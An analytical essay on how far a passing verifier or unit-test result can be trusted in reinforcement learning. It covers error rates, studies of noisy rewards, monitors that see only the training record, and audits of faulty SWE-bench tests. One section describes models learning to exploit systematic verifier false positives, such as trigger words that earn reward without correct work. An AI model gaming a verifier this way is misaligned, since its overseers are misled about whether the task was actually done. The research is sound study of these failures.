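The best objection to the stronger conclusion is that every instrument depends on human choices. People chose the mercury, the scale markings and how long a thermometer stays in a patient's mouth, but the thermometer still measures temperature. The physicist Pierre Duhem, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, observed that anyone using a manometer, which measures pressure, has in mind both a set of glass tubes filled with mercury and an idealized device containing a perfect fluid, to which the laws of physics apply. The physicist reasons about the idealized device. If relying on human ideas made a reading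 an opinion, measurements in physics would be opinions too.

The objection refutes the claim that human choices make a verdict subjective, but it doesn't show that a pass is like a temperature reading. A thermometer gives only a reading, such as 37.9°C, and a doctor has to add a threshold to decide whether the patient has a fever. At that reading, the patient has a fever if the threshold is 37.5°C but not if it is 38°C. In a unit test, the returned value corresponds to the reading and the expected value to the threshold.

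We can also separate the two parts by asking, as Turner does, what people would revise. If a thermometer shows 90°C in water boiling at sea level, we conclude that the thermometer is faulty, because it is supposed to match the water's temperature. But a grading program marks down a median function that returns 2 when the test expects 2.5, because the function is supposed to match the test.

A defender of the thermometer analogy can reply that nature fixes some thresholds, such as the boiling point of water at a given pressure, and that the expected value of 2 for [1, 2, 3] is just as fixed. Some expected values therefore involve more discretion than others, and a way to find out how much would help.

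### Varying the author and varying the work

This reference proposes two thought experiments to separate judgment from observation in a verdict. If we change the author's opinion but keep the work and the world fixed, any part of the verdict that changes is judgment. If we then change the work but keep the author fixed, any part that changes is observation.

The table shows both applied to the input [1, 2, 3, 4]. Each row is a program, and each column is an author with a different opinion about what to accept.

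| Program and the value it returns | Author expects 2.5 | Author expects 2 | Author accepts 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the middle two: 2.5 | pass | fail | pass |
| Takes the lower median: 2 | fail | pass | pass |
| Takes the upper median: 3 | fail | fail | pass |
| Returns the largest number: 4 | fail | fail | fail |

The lower-median program returns 2 every time, but the verdict in its row changes from fail to pass when the author changes. Within any column, the author stays the same and the verdict depends on what the program returned. A unit test's verdict therefore depends on both a result, such as "the program returned 2", and a judgment, such as "2.5 is the value to expect".

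The program in the bottom row fails with all three authors. It would pass if an author expected 4, but that expectation would be an error, like a wrong entry in an answer key. So the test detects whether a verdict depends on the author. Finding out whether that dependence leaves room for preference also requires asking how far competent authors could differ.

Another limit of the test is that it doesn't distinguish a unit test from the expert ratings that Silver and Sutton criticize, since an expert's verdict on a fitness plan also varies with both the expert and the plan. To see the difference, one has to change one thing about the work at a time. If the programmer adds a comment claiming that the function is thoroughly tested, the unit test's verdict stays the same, while a human reader might be impressed. The verdict also stays the same if the programmer makes the function scramble the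 user's list after computing the median, but in this case that is a weakness. These changes show which parts of the work affect a verifier's verdict, and often only a small part does.

### Judging beforehand and judging on sight

Barr and colleagues separate two kinds of human effort in testing, writing oracles and evaluating test outcomes. Both take judgment. A person who evaluates outcomes looks at the work and judges it each time, while a person who writes an oracle judges once, in advance, and a program then applies that judgment to all the work it checks.

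The disadvantage of judging in advance is that the author has to foresee what matters. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Smith recounts that the people assessing the threat didn't believe the report. The system was new, international tension wasn't especially high, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which its designers hadn't predicted. Smith argues that a proof of correctness wouldn't have helped, because the same people would probably have left the moon out of the specification too. The assessors caught the error by using facts that nobody had listed as relevant.

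Smith's other example is a contract for refrigerators. The buyer specifies a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a maximum power consumption, a price and a volume. The buyer also assumes that the refrigerator won't weigh more than a ton or fling projectiles across the room when someone opens the door, but no contract could list every such assumption. Human readers fill the gaps with common sense. A verifier checks only the conditions in its code, so a supplier could pass by meeting those conditions cheaply and ignoring everything else.

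The written conditions can also exclude good work. Smith imagines a customer who puts a running toaster in the refrigerator and complains that the refrigerator no longer stays below 6 degrees. The complaint is justified if the specification is read literally, but a person would dismiss it at once because ordinary use is an unstated condition.

Encoded judgment still has large practical advantages, most obviously its lower cost. *A Survey on Test Oracles* describes human oracles as error-prone, slow and very expensive, and automated ones as usually faster, cheaper and much more reliable. The difference is decisive at the scale of training. If a model answers 30,000 prompts eight times each, grading every answer once, at one minute per answer, would take a person 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

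Tests are also more consistent than human reviewers, who can disagree with one another and with their own earlier opinions. If the software environment stays the same, a deterministic program that passes today will pass tomorrow, and two identical programs will get the same verdict. A company comparing this year's model with last year's needs to know that the standard hasn't changed.

A verifier also applies the same tests whether a patch came from a famous laboratory or a student, and neither a confident explanation nor a long one affects the result. The author usually finalizes the tests before knowing who will take them and can't quietly change them after seeing who did well. Tests written around one particular fix may still favor patches that resemble it, but they will do so no matter who submits them.

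Judging in advance can also mean judging more carefully. A test author can look up definitions, consult the users and ask a colleague to check the expected values, while a grader with a queue of submissions has a minute for each. Smith thinks people should be uneasy about a plan to let a computer decide within seconds whether to launch missiles, and also about asking a person to decide that quickly.

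Finally, other people can inspect an encoded judgment. Anyone who opens the test file can find the line that expects 2.5 and object to it, which is much harder to do with a reviewer's general impression. But if that line is wrong, it is wrong for every submission, while one reviewer's mistake may affect only one or two. The author can correct the scores by changing the number and rerunning all the old submissions, but this won't undo any training that used the old line, because a model rewarded for averaging has already shifted toward averaging.

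## The case that a verifier is an instrument with error

A test suite with one wrong line may still separate most good programs from most bad ones. The measurement view treats a verifier as an instrument. It shares the outcome view's claim that there is a fact about whether the work succeeded, and the encoded-judgment view's claim that a pass can misrepresent that fact. On the measurement view, we can also often count the errors and use the counts to judge how far to trust a pass and to predict what will happen to a model trained on it.

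### Error rates and the value of a pass

Let r* be the reward the designer intends, which is 1 for a response that achieves the intended outcome and 0 for one that doesn't. Let r̃ be the reward the verifier gives. Two numbers describe its errors:

- The false-positive rate, ρ⁺ = P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0), is the share of wrong responses that pass.
- The false-negative rate, ρ⁻ = P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1), is the share of right responses that fail.

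A wrong response earns ρ⁺ on average, because it earns 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. A right response earns 1 − ρ⁻. Gupta and Joshi put both cases into one formula:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

When r* is 0, the formula gives ρ⁺, and when r* is 1, it gives 1 − ρ⁻. The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is right.

The factor in brackets is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is the pass rate of right responses minus the pass rate of wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that passes responses at random has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong responses pass more often than right ones.

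Suppose ρ⁺ is 0.1 and ρ⁻ is 0.3, so J is 0.6, and a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right. The verifier passes 140 of the 200 right answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. Only about 64% of the 220 passes are right, despite a false-positive rate of 10%, because most of the model's answers were wrong. If 800 of the 1,000 answers had been right, the same verifier would have passed 560 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and about 97% of the passes would have been right. A pass is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is right when the model gets more answers right.

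J alone doesn't determine how likely a passed answer is to be right. If we swap the two error rates, J is still 0.6, but the verifier now passes 180 of 200 right answers along with 240 wrong ones, so only 43% of the answers it passes are right.

Someone who knows both rates can also correct a benchmark score. The pass rate equals ρ⁺ plus J times the true accuracy, so a pass rate of 22% implies an accuracy of (0.22 − 0.10)/0.6, or 20%. If the error rates are the same for a second model that is right 30% of the time, it will score 28%. The benchmark understates the difference between the models but ranks them correctly.

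### What random errors do to training

The training procedure in RLVR compares each response with others to the same prompt. A right response earns J more than a wrong one on average, and subtracting the group's mean reward leaves that difference unchanged. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this fact to ask whether verifier errors affect only the rate of learning or also its fate, meaning the accuracy the model finally reaches. In the simplest version of their theory, every response is either good or bad, and p is the probability of a bad one. Training changes p at the rate

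dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, bad responses die out. If it is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if it is negative, the model gets worse until all its responses are bad.

In this theory, the verifier in the worked example would eventually produce as accurate a model as a perfect verifier would. When the model is right 20% of the time, J/σ is about 1.45 for that verifier and 2.5 for a perfect one, so the model learns a little under 60% as fast as it would with a perfect verifier. The equation also implies that a model that never produces a good response can't learn from any verifier, because training has nothing to reinforce.

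Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by deliberately corrupting the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the effect of errors in more detail. They trained the larger Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems from the MBPP collection, each with three unit tests. With a fixed probability, they inverted every test result for a whole group of responses, so passes counted as failures and vice versa. They made a new random draw each time a problem came up. They then scored the model on 90 other problems without inverting any results.

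With clean rewards, the model's average score late in training was 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. At the tested inversion rates up to 20%, the average was within one percentage point of that. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. These differences are uncertain because the team ran each setting only three to six times. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

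So many errors did so little damage because the groups with correct results outweighed the inverted ones. Inverting a group's results exactly reverses the push that the group gives the model, so if a fraction f of the groups is inverted, the average push is 1 − 2f times the clean one. This factor equals J when both error rates equal f, and at 20% it is still 0.6. Errors on individual responses seem to do more harm than errors on whole groups. With 10% of results inverted, the best score was 0.864 when the team inverted single responses and 0.891 when it inverted whole groups, although the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

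Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found similar tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems and flipped the rewards for every response to randomly chosen questions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% with 40% of the questions flipped. At 50%, training collapsed. Flipping 40% of the rewards leaves J at 0.2, so training still favors correct answers on balance, while flipping 50% brings J to 0. Lv and colleagues suggest that rewarding responses with wrong answers also does some good because they often contain useful reasoning, which may be true but isn't needed to explain this result.

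J can't be the whole explanation, however, because models differ. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen models that kept their gains in mathematics and science with 70% of the labels corrupted, while Llama's performance degraded at 50%. (Corrupting a label is milder than flipping a reward. A wrong entry in the answer key makes right answers fail, but few wrong answers will happen to match it.)

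The claim that errors affect only the rate of learning has mixed support too. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computation could close the accuracy gap caused by errors. It trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with added errors and generated more responses per prompt. Most of the gap remained, and each increase in computation helped less than the last. False negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did, but in the code experiments of Rad and colleagues, false positives did more harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, and at a J of 0.3 it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The theory describes where learning ends up if it continues indefinitely, but real training runs stop, so errors that only slow learning still leave the model worse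 when its run ends.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier is an instrument, we should be able to calibrate it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. One, the backward correction, replaces the verifier's reward with one that equals r* on average. Based on the formula for E[r̃ | r*], it subtracts ρ⁺ from the verifier's reward and divides by J. With the rates in the worked example, the reward is (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5 for a pass and −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17, for a fail. A right response passes 70% of the time, so on average it receives 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × (0.1/0.6) = 1. A wrong response passes 10% of the time and receives 0 on average.

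Dividing by J magnifies random variation more as J gets smaller. Group normalization would also cancel the correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that the corrections therefore have to come after that step. The forward correction instead adjusts the size of the model's updates. It needs only the false-negative rate and was more stable when errors were common.

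Someone still has to estimate the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues do this during training with an appeals mechanism, in which a small language model gives a second opinion on some rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when the team made the errors depend on an answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifier errors, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

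### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Most of the experiments so far drew errors at random, but the kind of verifier discussed here is a fixed program. Given the same tests, it always passes the median function that never sorts. Its error rates are averages over the responses a model produces, and training changes those responses.

Suppose a checker wrongly passes any response with a certain feature, and 1% of a model's wrong responses have it. Then ρ⁺ is 0.01, and if there are no false negatives, J is 0.99. Unlike the weather measured by a thermometer, the model can adapt to the checker. If it learns to include the feature in 90% of its wrong responses, ρ⁺ rises to 0.9 and J falls to 0.1, even though the checker hasn't changed.

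*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right, and systematic if it also depends on the particular question or response. To compare the two, the team trained models on sums of decimal numbers such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute these answers exactly, so the team could add errors of its choice to the verifier's reward and still track the intended reward.

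Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result, which agrees with most earlier work. Systematic false negatives usually did the same. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model first stopped using that format and then learned normally.

Systematic false positives were more harmful. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, almost every wrong response passed. Since the responses in a group then earned the same reward, the model had little to learn from, and its accuracy leveled off below what clean training reached.

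In two other experiments, the verifier passed any response that contained a certain word, with a different word in each experiment. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% with the first word and 0.6% with the second. The first word fitted easily into an ordinary solution, so the model kept doing the arithmetic. The second belonged to a style of response that led to wrong answers, and training reinforced the whole style.

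The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that one pattern of errors caused a collapse, while a symmetrical version with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau. The outcome depended more on how often the model produced the trigger at the start and how much extra reward it earned for it. A trigger that worked only half the time had little effect.

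These errors were artificial and limited to one arithmetic task, and the models were small. But Gupta and Joshi describe a similar divergence with an ordinary deterministic checker for logic puzzles. From about step 250, the checker's reward kept rising while performance on the intended task stalled.

### When weak tests did little harm

Some false positives are systematic but give the model nothing to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the original MBPP tests and preregistered the hypotheses and analysis for the main comparison. Two groups of training runs used the same 250 problems, the same small Qwen coding model and the same random seeds. In one group, a program earned the reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem. In the other, it had to pass about a hundred automatically generated tests from MBPP+, an extended collection. Zhang then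 scored both groups on held-out problems with the extended tests.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but after 400 steps the models trained on them were only 0.20 points behind on the held-out problems. The upper confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand.

Random noise would average out over many encounters with a problem, but these errors couldn't, because the tests rewarded the same wrong programs every time. Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model was already making and didn't teach it to look for gaps in the tests. False positives were as common in the first training steps as in later ones, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. The errors were also predictable. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and counted how many passed the original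 tests but failed the extended ones. This count had a correlation of 0.80 with the reward that later went to false positives on each problem.

Here the errors distorted the score much more than the learning, so the training reward overstated progress. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, either of which might give a model more chances to find and use the gaps.

### Scores that rise without an informative verifier

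A series of experiments has shown that a model can improve after training against a verifier even when the rewards are deliberately uninformative about which answers are right. Improvement alone therefore doesn't show that the rewards supplied that information. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi recount, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. J was 0, so the theory predicts no systematic learning, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

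Lv and colleagues obtained a comparable result by rewarding the use of 40 phrases common in careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", without checking any answers. Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, less than six points below its peak with correct rewards. Its accuracy later declined because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer.

Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. The first is that a common step in the training algorithm, which limits the size of each update, amplifies the model's existing habits, some of which happen to help. The second is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave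 stable gains. The third is that strong models, including some outside the Qwen family, benefit from almost any training of this kind.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports a version of the third explanation. Uninformative rewards consistently failed when the model was weak at the task, as Llama was at mathematics and both tested models were at hard logic puzzles. The paper argues that contamination alone can't explain this pattern. It also reports that correct rewards worked best.

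The debate is unresolved, but any of the three explanations would weaken the usual evidence for the measurement view. Robustness to noise may show that J stayed positive or that the model needed little information from the verifier. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. A rise in accuracy like R1-Zero's on AIME therefore does not by itself show that a verifier is accurate. A better test is to train the same model with random rewards as well and score both versions on problems published after the model was built.

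### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues prove that the record of a training run is not, in general, enough to find a verifier's false positives, even though the record contains every response, reward and update.

Suppose three people each ask a model to "return the middle value of a list" and train it on the two original tests, [1, 2, 3] → 2 and [5] → 5. Alice wants the median, Bob wants the value in the middle position whether or not the list is sorted, and Carol would be happy with either. They start with the same model and use the same random numbers. Some of the model's programs sort the list and some don't, and both kinds pass the tests.

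The three training runs are identical, since what each person wants never enters the procedure. But the programs that don't sort are false positives for Alice, the programs that do sort are false positives for Bob, and Carol has none. Moya and colleagues derive three limits from situations like this:

- **Detection.** No monitor that sees only the record can tell whether there are any false positives. It will raise the same alarm for Alice and Carol, and so will be wrong about one of them.
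- **Identification.** Knowing that there are some false positives doesn't reveal which responses they are. If a monitor marks a program as wrong, it may be right for Alice, but then it is mistaken for Bob.
- **Control.** No adjustment that relies only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce false positives without also reducing correct responses. Making the model sort more often helps Alice and hurts Bob.

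The proof covers any quantity computable from the record, including the model's internal parameters, so better logs would not help. It assumes that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, and that the verifier's verdicts are the only available information about correctness. It also assumes, to simplify the mathematics, that the verifier has no false negatives. Dropping that assumption would only add to the possibilities that the record can't distinguish.

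The result applies to guarantees that must hold whatever the person wanted. It doesn't imply that every monitor fails in practice, because knowledge of the task can rule out some possibilities. If the prompt had said "median", anyone who knew the word could have used that knowledge, which comes from outside the verifier, to rule out Bob's interpretation and find the programs that don't sort.

Moya and colleagues propose to supply it through audits, each of which reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. They use the audited errors to train the model away from similar responses, and they remove any part of this correction that would slow the growth in passes. If the pass rate keeps growing while false positives decline, correct responses must be increasing. The formal guarantee requires that audits cover every false positive the model might produce and that the correction be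 strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward.

One experiment tested audits on a language model that had to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only part of each answer. Researchers first trained the model so that about 30% of its responses were correct, 30% were false positives (wrong but accepted), and 40% were rejected. The experiment therefore shows how false positives grow, not how a model discovers them. Ordinary training raised the pass rate on test prompts to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. When every accepted response was audited, 97.2% of responses were correct, and when a quarter of accepted responses were audited, 95.2% were.

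### Who supplies the intended reward

Every error rate compares the verifier with r*, and an experiment can't measure either rate until somebody decides what r* is. The training studies made this decision in different ways:

| Study | What determined the reward in training | What stood for the intended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | An arithmetic checker with added errors | The exact sum |
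| Lv and colleagues | An answer key, with some rewards flipped | Agreement with an answer key |
| Plesner and colleagues | MBPP's three tests, with some results inverted | MBPP's three tests |
| Zhang | MBPP's original tests | The extended tests, followed by an audit |
| Moya and colleagues | A checker that read part of each answer | The whole answer, under the given rules |

Plesner and colleagues treat MBPP's original tests as error-free and measure noise against them, though they point out that passing a finite set of tests doesn't prove a program correct. Zhang treats the same tests as a faulty instrument. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones therefore counts as a success for Plesner and colleagues and as a false positive for Zhang.

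The extended tests had errors too. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives that had earned a reward in the main experiment, using written rules and human rulings on how to apply them. Only 47.57% were actually wrong. The rest included programs that had failed because of quirks in the extended tests. By that standard, the original tests were considerably more accurate than they had seemed, although neither the programs nor the tests had changed.

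Checker errors have also distorted studies of wrong answer keys, making incorrect rewards look less harmful than they are. Earlier work had found that a model trained on answers that were supposedly all incorrect did only about 5% worse than one trained on clean data. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, describes research by Zhu and Kang which found that much of that data was in fact correct, which explained the result. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang collected a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% were right, because the reference answers were incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. When the model was trained on answers that really were wrong, accuracy fell by more than 9%.

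Gupta and Joshi remark that fixing r* "is already a choice", and that choice can change the sign of J. Suppose 100 programs receive the list [1, 2, 3, 4]. Fifty average the middle two numbers and return 2.5, 30 take the lower median and return 2, and 20 return the largest number, 4. The verifier's expected answer is 2.5, so it passes the first 50.

| What the person who set the task wanted | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | J |
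|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the middle two | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either convention | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| The lower median | 0.71 | 1 | −0.71 |

The verifier, the programs and the verdicts are the same in every row. The verifier is perfect in the top row, but in the bottom row, if Rad and colleagues are right, training with it would lead a model to stop giving the wanted answer. J therefore depends on the goal and the set of responses as well as on the verifier, whereas a thermometer's accuracy depends almost entirely on the thermometer.

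The measurement view needs no human judgment where facts settle r*, as they do for a decimal sum. Everywhere else it depends on the encoded-judgment view, because somebody has to say what counts as success before anyone can count the errors. But once Alice has said that she wants the median, how often her tests pass programs that compute something else is a matter of fact, and she can estimate it by having someone audit a sample.

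An auditor usually supplies r* and, unlike the test author, can read and run the finished program before judging it. When such an audit is the standard, the verifier's false-positive rate is how often the auditor rejects work that passed the judgment the test author made in advance.

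## Whether tests settle what a program was asked to do

A test suite covers a finite number of inputs. Passing it shows that a program matches the test author's expectations on those inputs, which many different programs can do. Suppose a median function will only receive lists of three digits. There are 1,000 such lists, so testing ten leaves 990 untested. If a program can return any of ten digits for each untested list, 10⁹⁹⁰ different functions pass, and only one of them always returns the median. Another hundred tests would reduce that number to 10⁸⁹⁰. A real median function accepts lists of any length, so no finite suite can rule out every wrong function.

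Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion. But almost all of those functions return arbitrary digits on the untested lists, and nobody trying to compute a median would write one. Programmers and language models choose from a much smaller set of sensible attempts, and a few good tests may separate the right ones from the wrong ones. For example, the list [3, 1, 2] catches the function that never sorts. The counting argument shows that a suite can't guarantee correctness, but only evidence about real suites and real programs can show how often that matters.

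Task descriptions also leave details open, as "return the median" leaves open what to return for a list of even length. Tests can therefore reject programs that do what the description asks, as well as accept programs that don't. Auditors have found many cases of both in SWE-bench and the benchmarks that followed it.

### Tests that demand too much

When OpenAI screened SWE-bench in 2024, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, with three developers on each. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer reported a serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some good ones.

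In scikit-learn-14520, one of the tasks with an unfair test, a user of a Python machine learning library reports that a setting called `copy` has no effect and asks whether they are missing something. A solution that only makes the setting work would fail the test, which requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, in the particular wording that contributors chose while discussing the original fix.

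The 500 tasks chosen after this screening became SWE-bench Verified, but some were still faulty. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), Brand and Denain of Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that 5–10% of these tasks are faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an estimate of 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

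In February 2026, OpenAI published a higher figure from an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and enforced implementation details that a correct fix could do without. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for features that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults.

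These percentages come to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the engineers didn't examine the other 362 tasks. But o3 solved those tasks consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution that a model can find.

The two estimates differ partly because the auditors counted different things as faults. Brand and Denain tried to be strict, and counted one task as invalid because its issue reported a failure with negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. Another auditor might say that anyone fixing the hours should have thought of the minutes. Brand and Denain note that a looser standard would bring their figure closer to 5%.

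Other cases are less debatable. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. Python programmers can label a variable with its type, as in `a: str`. In the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores these labels and asks to see `a : String` in the diagram. The contributor who fixed the problem put some of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If a model gives its function another name, or does without one, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run, so the model fails the task even if its diagrams are correct. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks of this kind from SWE-bench, but neither their filter nor the reviewers in 2024 removed this one.

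The tests for the task sympy-18199 cover more than its description does. The function `nthroot_mod` solves equations in modular arithmetic. Given 289, 5 and 17, it has to find every x from 0 to 16 for which x⁵ and 289 leave the same remainder when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, the remainder is 0 and x = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. The task description comes from an issue about this missing root, while the tests come from a pull request that also addressed two other issues and extended the function to moduli that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, so models often add the missing root correctly but fail the other tests.

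Those tests would be reasonable for someone who had read all three issues, so it's not obvious that the tests are wrong. By its next audit, OpenAI had renamed the fault from wide tests to underspecified prompts. The mismatch is the same, but the new name moves the blame from the tests to the description. Deciding which of the two to correct requires knowing what someone wanted the program to do, as it did for the median program that returned 2.

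That next audit, in July 2026, covered SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended in February as a replacement for Verified. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and their reviews put the number of broken ones at 249, or 34.1%. The faults fell mainly into four categories:

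- Overly strict tests enforce details that the description doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- Misleading prompts point toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

The two groups differed most over low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

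OpenAI's own models are scored on both benchmarks, so the company benefits if people blame failures on the tests. It also picked the 138 Verified tasks from those its model struggled with, a method much better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. Independent audits are therefore useful, and SWE-Bench Pro has had several.

*swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of the full set that looked for tasks nobody could solve from the description. Some tests required the name of a class exactly as the original contributor had written it. The post's author reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. The creators of the original SWE-bench, by contrast, had worked with OpenAI on the 2024 screening. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used language models to compare each description with its tests and reference fix,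 and to examine why four coding agents had failed. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports on another corrected edition, whose builders started from problems that users had reported publicly. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score each task's tests from 0 to 100 and set a threshold of 80.

| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | Tasks with a reported problem, out of 731 |
|---|---|
| *swe bench pro is even worse* | 15–24% |
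| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, on publicly reported problems | 119 (16%) |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 (27%) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 (34%) |
| *SWEPatchTest*, below the threshold | 270 (37%) |

It isn't surprising that the audits' results vary, since some counted only unsolvable tasks and others included tests that were too weak. Several used language models as judges, and those models may share blind spots, but the human engineers reported more faults than OpenAI's agents did. Although OpenAI had an interest in the result, its finding doesn't seem unusual.

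### Tests that demand too little

A decade ago, researchers who build programs that repair bugs automatically met the opposite problem, tests that accept incorrect patches. They call a patch plausible if it passes the tests and correct if it fixes the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes two studies from 2015. In one, most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting the feature that contained the bug. In the other, researchers read 84 plausible patches and judged only 11 correct. Those repair programs had access to the tests and could search for any patch that passed. SWE-bench hides its tests, which prevents that kind of search but doesn't make the tests more thorough.

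Benchmarks of short exercises also had weak tests. The EvalPlus project wrote more tests for MBPP and for HumanEval, a similar set of Python exercises. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase at 80 times, and *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates fell by 15–20%.

Adding tests to SWE-bench is harder, because a patch may affect many files in a large project. Several groups have still done it, using language models to generate the new tests. They use the original human fix as the standard and run the new tests on patches that had already passed the existing ones.

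In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the tests. When a submitted patch and the human fix behaved differently, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests across Verified and a smaller selection called Lite. One task, from the plotting library Seaborn, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test has missing values in both x and y. One submitted patch dropped the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the test, but it fails when a value is missing only from x.

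The team identified 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as passes, but weak tests explain only some of them. On Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches. The team found another 79, two of them apparently the same, by repairing the program that reads the test log, which had been treating comments in the log as test names. So almost half of the wrong verdicts on Verified came from misreading the test results.

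Wang and colleagues looked at 877 passing patches from three coding systems. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so they first ran all the tests that the projects' developers had written. An average of 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a small language model write tests that would pass with the human fix and fail with the submitted patch, or the reverse. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. The researchers inspected 77 of those patches and judged 22 to be definitely wrong.

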